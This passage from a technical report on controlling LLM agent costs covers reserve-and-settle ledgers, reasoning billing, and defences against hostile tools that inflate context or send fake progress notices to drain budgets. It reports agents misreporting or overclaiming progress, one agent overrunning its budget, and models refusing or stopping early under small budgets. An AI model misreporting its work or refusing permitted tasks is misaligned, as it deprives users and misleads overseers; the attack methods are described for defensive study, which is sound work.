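The reservation must cover the call, but reserving too much prevents useful work. By default, Khan's library estimates the number of input tokens from the length of the text in bytes. It doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, because complicated tool descriptions produced up to 1.88 times as many tokens as expected. It also reserves the full output allowance. As a result, it sets aside four to six times what a typical workload costs. Across 5,190 calls, the average ratio of reserved to actual cost was 6.2, but the median was 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large margins.

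The unused part of each reservation returns to the budget after the call, so it doesn't increase the bill. But if the host reserved $1.50 for every 30-cent call in the stock check, a run that makes one call at a time would have to stop after twelve calls, with $1.40 unspent. Only three calls could run at once, compared with thirteen if the host reserved 38 cents for each.

Khan tested tighter estimates. An adaptive version of the byte-based method lowered the median ratio to 2.1 without delaying calls. Counting with the provider's own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1 but took an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Over 50 calls, that adds 47 to 87 seconds, which is acceptable for an overnight report but annoying for a buyer waiting for an answer.

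Lowering the output maximum can reduce the amount reserved more than a better token count can. The first call of the stock check uses 6,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens and costs 1.4 cents. With an output maximum of 10,000, the host has to reserve 11.2 cents for it, eight times the actual cost. With a maximum of 1,000, it reserves 2.2 cents. But if the maximum is too low, the provider cuts off the reply and still charges for it.

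### Hidden reasoning

Khan excluded reasoning models from the library's guarantee, saying that providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. Writing for OpenAI in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty explains that `max_tokens` described both the tokens OpenAI billed and the tokens it returned. The two numbers diverged when the o1 models began to hide their reasoning, so OpenAI introduced `max_completion_tokens`.

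Two of the largest providers now have limits that cover both reasoning and visible text. These are OpenAI's `max_output_tokens`, according to *Reasoning models*, and Anthropic's `max_tokens`, which *Extended thinking* describes as a hard limit on total output. A host that reserves the full value of the relevant setting therefore reserves enough for both. Khan's advice to rely mainly on provider settings for reasoning, such as Anthropic's `budget_tokens`, is out of date. Anthropic treats `budget_tokens` as a target that the model may exceed, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject requests that use it. Operators who use other providers need to check whether the output limit includes reasoning.

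Under these limits, a model may use its whole allowance on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting to experiment with these models allow at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At $10 per million tokens, the host would have to reserve 25 cents for the output of each call, a twentieth of the manufacturer's budget.

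Costs can also change when the agent's code does not. Anthropic's Claude 5 and later models reason by default and hide the reasoning text. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that moving an application from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a newer model may add charges for reasoning even if the request is otherwise the same. The output limit still bounds each call, but the run uses up its budget faster. Newer Claude models also keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it as input on later calls. An estimate based only on visible text would therefore be too low.

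### Wrong usage reports and old prices

Settlement relies on accurate usage reports. Khan simulated 1,000 runs in which the provider reported half the true cost. The host returned too much credit after each call, and 666 runs exceeded the budget, with an average excess of 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every run exceeded the budget, by 138% on average. Correcting the ledger against the true bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, but 593 of 1,000 runs still exceeded the budget. Few operators could check that often, because billing data can arrive hours late.

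A host that doesn't trust the usage reports can count each reservation as fully used and return none of it to the budget. Under-reporting then can't cause overspending, but if reservations are five times the actual usage, the run can use only about a fifth of its budget.

An outdated price list, like a wrong usage report, can make the host miscount spending. If a provider raises its prices by 25% and the host keeps using the old ones, a $5 limit can permit $6.25 of real spending. A new tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens can also make reservations too small. The host can reduce these risks by pinning the model version and checking prices before each run.

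### Comparing the systems

The available systems differ mainly in where they keep the count and whether they reserve money.

| System | Where it keeps the count | How it decides | Possible overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM proxy budget | In a gateway outside the agent | Compares the costs recorded so far with the budget | The cost of the calls in progress |
| Agent Contracts | In software around the agent | Checks usage between actions | One call for each active agent |
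| Khan's library | Inside the agent's program | Reserves before each call | None, if estimates, prices and usage reports are right |
| Bounded Autonomy | In the host's gateway | Reserves before each call | None, if every call goes through the gateway and stays within its reservation |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | On each machine, with a gateway that checks requests | Reserves, and keeps uncertain reservations | None, under similar assumptions |

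A proxy budget permits some excess, but it works with agents in any programming language, and its count survives when an agent restarts. The budget usually applies to an access key, so an operator who wants to limit each run would need to issue a separate key for each.

Agent Contracts can also avoid overspending if the developer adds a check before each call. In Khan's comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a budget large enough for one call but not two, Agent Contracts with this check performed as well as Khan's library and a locked Python counter. But the developer has to remember to add the check everywhere the program calls a model.

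Ye and Tan report that their system cut token use by 90% on 70 programming problems, from an average of 34,606 to 3,461. That reduction overstates the effect of the budget alone, because the agents with a budget could make only three attempts instead of six and also saw how much they had used. The agents with a budget solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% for those without one. The difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in the success rate.

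### Resources that tokens don't measure

A token ledger doesn't record the load from a script that keeps two processor cores busy for a minute, because the script uses no tokens while it runs. Chen and colleagues therefore set separate limits on the number of model calls and tool calls, the length of each tool call, the size of its result and the duration of the whole run. Their tests allowed 400 tool calls of up to 120 seconds each but limited the whole run to 2,100 seconds, which is enough for only 17 calls of the maximum length if the agent makes one call at a time.

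Because parallel and background scripts can escape these time limits, the host can apply the reserve-and-settle method to processor time too. For a script with two cores and a 60-second timeout, it would reserve 120 CPU-seconds. Once all the script's processes have ended, it would read the actual use from the kernel's `cpu.stat` file and return the difference to the budget.

A host needs to record fees for paid tools in a dollar ledger. Chen and colleagues' token ledger leaves out these fees, so with their limit of 400 tool calls, an agent could spend $800 on $2 database queries without exceeding any limit. A host with a dollar ledger would reserve $2 before each query, just as it reserves money for a model call.

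Result size needs its own limit because a large result costs nothing until the agent's next model call. Without caching, a hostile tool that returned 125,000 tokens would add 25 cents to the input cost of every later call. The ledger would still keep total spending under a $5 budget, but the run would end much sooner. A size limit in the gateway lets the host shorten or reject the result before it enters the conversation.

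Deadlines differ from the other limits because time passes whether or not the agent acts, and the host can't return unused minutes to an account. Before each call, the host can only compare the clock with the deadline and shorten the call's timeout to fit the time left.

A call may need several of these resources at once. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a list of separate amounts, such as money, paid calls and records changed, and don't let credit of one kind be used for another unless the operator has approved the exchange. The host should reserve everything a call needs in one atomic operation. Otherwise, if two sub-agents each need both money and a query, one could reserve the last of the money and the other the last permitted query, and neither could proceed.

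## Setting limits that leave room for long legitimate tasks

Reserving money before each call keeps an agent within its budget, but the operator still has to set that budget. A $1 limit on the stock-checking agent might cut off a buyer's request to compare 80 suppliers. A $20 limit would let that request finish, but every hostile web page or invoice could then waste up to $20.

### Why no single cap separates honest runs from attacks

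Legitimate tasks vary widely in how many tokens they use. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem, although the usual gap was about twofold. Experts' estimates of how long a task will take only weakly predict its token use. Of the tasks they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour. Token use also depends on how the request is worded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%.

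About a quarter of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues priced cost 10 cents or less. In a later test, 24 long but legitimate workflows cost an average of about 11 cents each when the budget allowed it. The two experiments used different models and prices, but a 10-cent cap would have missed the cheaper attacks and cut off a lot of legitimate work.

Suppose the manufacturer has cost records for 1,000 honest runs and simulates 1,000 attacked ones. Most honest runs are cheap, but a few long ones cost as much as an attacked one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

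| Cap per run | Honest runs stopped | Attacked runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 300 | 950 |
| $2 | 120 | 800 |
| $5 | 30 | 400 |
| $10 | 5 | 150 |

Raising the cap from $2 to $5 lets 90 more legitimate runs finish, but it also lets 400 more attacked runs finish. The 400 attacked runs that the host still stops each cost about $5 instead of $2. As long as some legitimate runs cost more than some attacked ones, no cap can stop all the attacks without also stopping some legitimate runs.

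The manufacturer can reduce the overlap by setting different caps for different kinds of work, such as $1 for a run triggered by a stranger's email and $20 for an employee's overnight research. Zhang and colleagues recommend layering such limits, so that a user or developer can tighten a limit set by someone with more authority but can't loosen it.

### Four checks before the next call

Zhang and colleagues also look at how a run spends money. Their host makes four checks and stops the run if any fails. They tested three groups of settings.

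| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input from one turn to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first input | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times the first input |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
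| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth check is meant to catch a tool that suddenly adds a lot of text. Let $p_t$ be the number of input tokens in turn $t$, and let $\Delta p_t$ be the increase since the previous turn. With the moderate settings, the host stops the run if

$$\Delta p_t > 10{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\frac{\Delta p_t}{p_1} > 3 \ \text{ and }\ \Delta p_t > 2{,}000\right)$$

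In the first stock check, the initial input has 6,000 tokens. The model's reply and the supplier's catalogue add 4,200, or 0.7 times the initial input, so the run continues. If the initial input had only 1,000 tokens, the same 4,200 tokens would be 4.2 times the input, and the host would stop the run. The 2,000-token minimum prevents short results from triggering the check when the initial input is tiny.

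These settings suit small sessions. The manufacturer's calls with 140,000 input tokens would exceed even the relaxed limit. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to work out their own values.

To test the checks, Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks. The checks stopped every attack under all three groups of settings. The growth check usually acted first, often on the second turn. In one direct attack, the host stopped the run at 2.2 cents with the growth check and at 15.1 cents without it. A simple ceiling of 20,000 input tokens also stopped all six types of attack, but it let through an average of 26% of each recorded attack, compared with 5% for a slightly modified growth check.

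With moderate settings, the growth check raised two false alarms in 1,050 legitimate executions, both in sessions with unusually small first inputs. The rate is low, but it covers only one of the four checks. The executions also averaged about three turns each, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

Replaying recorded attacks doesn't show how an attacker or agent would respond to a defence. A real attacker whose large return ends the run could try smaller ones next time, and a real agent might switch to another tool. The replays also don't show whether the agent could still have completed the user's task. Zhang and colleagues also ran the checks live against 25 attack sessions. The checks stopped 23, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate live setup, the checks blocked ten attacks and let 20 legitimate four-step tasks finish. The live tests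 confirm that the host can act before the next model call, but they don't measure how well it would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting.

### Letting long tasks continue

The moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns was too strict for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 60 runs of legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted every run at the sixth turn. They then made the depth limit depend on growth in the retained history, so that a long series of small steps could continue. The new limit interrupted none of the 60 runs, and the full set of checks still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, they developed the new limit using the same 60 runs, so its perfect score is probably optimistic. The 10-cent cost cap, which they left unchanged, still stopped seven of the legitimate runs.

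A cost cap can release money in stages. In one design, a run starts with 10 cents, and the host raises the limit to 13 cents after verifying seven of ten milestones and to 16 cents after verifying all ten, which leaves money for the final answer. On 24 workflows with the model Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 with the staged budget and 13 with a fixed cap of 10 cents. The fixed cap cut off nine workflows before they finished, and the staged budget cut off none. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

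Part of the difference may come from caching. The fixed-cap version succeeded in nine of 12 workflows when it ran second and could reuse text the provider had already cached, but in only four of 12 when it ran first. The staged version succeeded in 11 of 12 whether it ran first or second.

The staged version could also spend up to 16 cents, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed 16-cent cap, which might have completed just as many workflows. Staging should reduce the loss from an attacked run that makes no progress from 16 cents to 10, but the experiment included no attacks, so it couldn't test this.

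### Who decides that the agent has made progress

A staged budget is only as reliable as the evidence that unlocks it. The malicious server described earlier, which made agents write long filler sequences, sent a progress notice after each one. If the host accepted these notices as evidence, the server could unlock more money by sending more notices. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't let reports from the model or a tool release money. Chen and colleagues follow the same rule in "Bounded Autonomy", where the host independently checks the result, for example by reading an order record through a trusted interface.

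Models also misreport their progress when nobody is attacking them. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, told agents in simulated customer-service tasks to label every message with the current stage of the work, then compared the labels with the actual state of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 5.8% to 11.5% of the time in between. After the researchers removed some extra formatting from GPT-6 Astra's replies, its labels were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time once the task was complete.

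Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable but wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. A host that relied on those labels would therefore withhold money from honest runs more often than it released money too early. Agents also make the opposite mistake of overstating their progress. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found.

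Some tasks have milestones that ordinary software can check, such as a program passing its tests or an order appearing in a database. In the stock check, the host can confirm that the agent has recorded a price for each of the 80 suppliers on the buyer's list. Progress is harder to check when an agent is doing open-ended research or investigating an unexplained bug, because it may do useful work for a long time before it produces anything to check.

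A badly chosen milestone can also help an attacker. If every new supplier counted as progress, the web page with 300 supposed suppliers would provide 300 milestones. The host can avoid this by fixing the list of milestones before the run starts. For work without checkable milestones, a person can approve extra spending, or the operator can accept a fixed cap and have the agent save partial results as it goes.

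### Sizing a budget from past runs

In "Bounded Autonomy", Chen and colleagues calculate each subtask's token allowance from runs without attacks. For every subtask that the host verified as complete, they work out the starting balance it would have needed, including enough to cover the reservation for each call. They then calculate the allowance in four steps:

1. For each past task, they take the need of its most demanding subtask.
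2. They find the 95th percentile of these amounts, the level that covers 95% of the past tasks.
3. They repeat the calculation with some tasks left out, measure how far the omitted tasks exceed or fall short of the result, and adjust the estimate to cover about 95% of them.
4. They compare this estimate with the reservation for the subtask's first call, take the larger amount and add 2%.

If the estimate is 150,000 tokens and the first call needs a reservation of 30,000, the subtask gets 153,000.

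The method does not guarantee that 95% of future tasks will fit. It also needs at least 19 past tasks to calculate the adjustment in the third step. Chen and colleagues' experiment had 23 past airline tasks, so the single worst case determined the adjustment. A small practice category had only three, too few for the published rule to work.

The estimate is the same for every subtask of a given kind of work, such as airline bookings. An easy subtask may therefore get as large a budget as the hardest one, and an attacker can waste whatever the easy one doesn't need. The past runs must also be free of attacks, because a few attacked runs with high resource use could raise the budget for every subtask.

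### A recovery allowance that never refills

A strict budget can stop a legitimate subtask just before it finishes. Chen and colleagues therefore reserve 10% of each run's total tokens for recovery. If a subtask exhausts its allowance, gets stuck in a loop or suffers a temporary fault, the host can pause it, rebuild the model's input from verified facts without the suspicious content, and let it continue. Each run gets at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the reserve. Otherwise, an attacker could keep causing interruptions to obtain more tokens.

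They compared this system with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the defences, mostly on simulated customer-service tasks. Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Task success with the defence |
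|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four insertions of 128 KiB of text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, down from 57% |
| One tool output enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, up from 43% |

The reduction was small for false errors partly because that attack did little damage. It added about 39,000 tokens to the undefended agent's normal use, and the defence removed roughly 30% of them. The enlarged output added more than 730,000, and the defence removed about 96%.

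Strict limits on recovery attempts may lower task success when insertions are repeated. With up to three insertions, the defended agent completed about as many tasks as the undefended one, or slightly more. Its success rate fell below the undefended agent's only at four insertions. Each run allows three recovery attempts, so the fourth insertion may have interrupted runs that had none left, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

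Across all strengths of attack, the recovery allowance raised task success from 21% to 58% for repeated insertions, from 23% to 64% for enlarged outputs and from 31% to 55% for false errors. Without it, the defence would have saved tokens largely by abandoning tasks. The runs used only 19% to 39% of the tokens set aside for recovery, depending on the attack.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system also saved the most on enlarged outputs, about 74%. It again completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent under the strongest repeated insertions, and now also under the largest number of false errors. In all these tests, the attacks followed a fixed pattern that didn't adapt to the defence.

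### Attackers who stay under the thresholds

An attacker who knows or guesses the thresholds can stay below them. A tool that adds 1,900 tokens per turn never triggers the moderate growth check, however long the run lasts. An attacker using the adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues tested doesn't need to know the settings, because each further call is a sign that the last return was small enough.

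Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sequences with full knowledge of the thresholds, most of them designed to avoid the growth check. With the moderate settings, the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents, because its final call took the total past the 10-cent cap. The recorded cross-tool attack reached 12.8 cents. Reserving each call's maximum cost before making it would prevent this.

The fixed depth limit caught several of the slow sequences. The growth-based version would probably let them continue until they reached another limit, since these attacks are designed to grow slowly. It therefore spares long legitimate workflows but also helps a patient attacker, which makes the cumulative cap more important.

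If the cap per run is *B* and the attacker can trigger *n* runs, the largest possible loss is

$$L_{\max} = n \times B$$

Every run in an attack can look normal. Only a limit across runs, such as the daily sub-budget for outside triggers, can reduce *n*. If the budget grows in stages as the task progresses, *B* is the budget at the final stage, because a malicious tool can let the real task advance to that stage while making every step use more resources.

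Detection is still useful against careless attackers. It stopped one direct attack after 2.2 cents of spending, well below the cap. But an operator estimating the worst case should assume that detection fails and every triggered run spends its full budget.

### Agents that know their remaining budget

Another way to make room for long tasks is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left, so that it can plan. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a short notice after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits remaining. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions.

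| Limit per tool | Notice shown | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |

With the notice and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it did with a limit of 100 and no notice, while making 40.4% fewer searches and costing 31.3% less. The saving depended on the tighter limit, which software outside the model enforced. At a limit of 10, the notice helped the agent work well but raised the cost, because the agent used more of its allowance.

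Anthropic offers a similar feature for some Claude models, which shows the model a countdown of tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. The countdown also counts each token once, whereas the provider charges for the history each time a call resends it. In the earlier 50-call example, the countdown would fall by about 50,000 tokens, but the manufacturer would pay for 1.3 million input tokens.

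A budget that is clearly too small can make Claude refuse a task or stop early. Anthropic recommends measuring what real tasks use and setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile. A hard cap at that level would stop about one in 100 legitimate tasks, even if future tasks resembled the measured ones.

Knowing the budget doesn't ensure that an agent stays within it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to process millions of similar items, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and knew that the host would end the run at the limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the limit, eight of them before delivering a complete output. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of samples through paid model calls. The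 budget ran out soon afterwards.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Some results improved greatly, including Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text, which rose from 0.713 to 0.929 (guessing scores 0.5). Originally, 48 of the 60 runs had done clearly worse than the same model did when it answered each item separately. With the new runs included, 47 still did. The limit therefore greatly lowered the scores of a few honest runs, but most of the weak results had other causes.

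Agents are also poor at judging whether they can finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) showed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each step to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. All five underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

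Their warnings could still save money. Ending a run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator might accept the lower success rate to reduce ordinary waste.

A budget notice is much less dependable as protection against an attack, a case Lin and colleagues did not test. Like a limit written into the model's instructions, it can fail if a hostile tool returns output suggesting that one more call will finish the job, so the host still has to be able to refuse that call.
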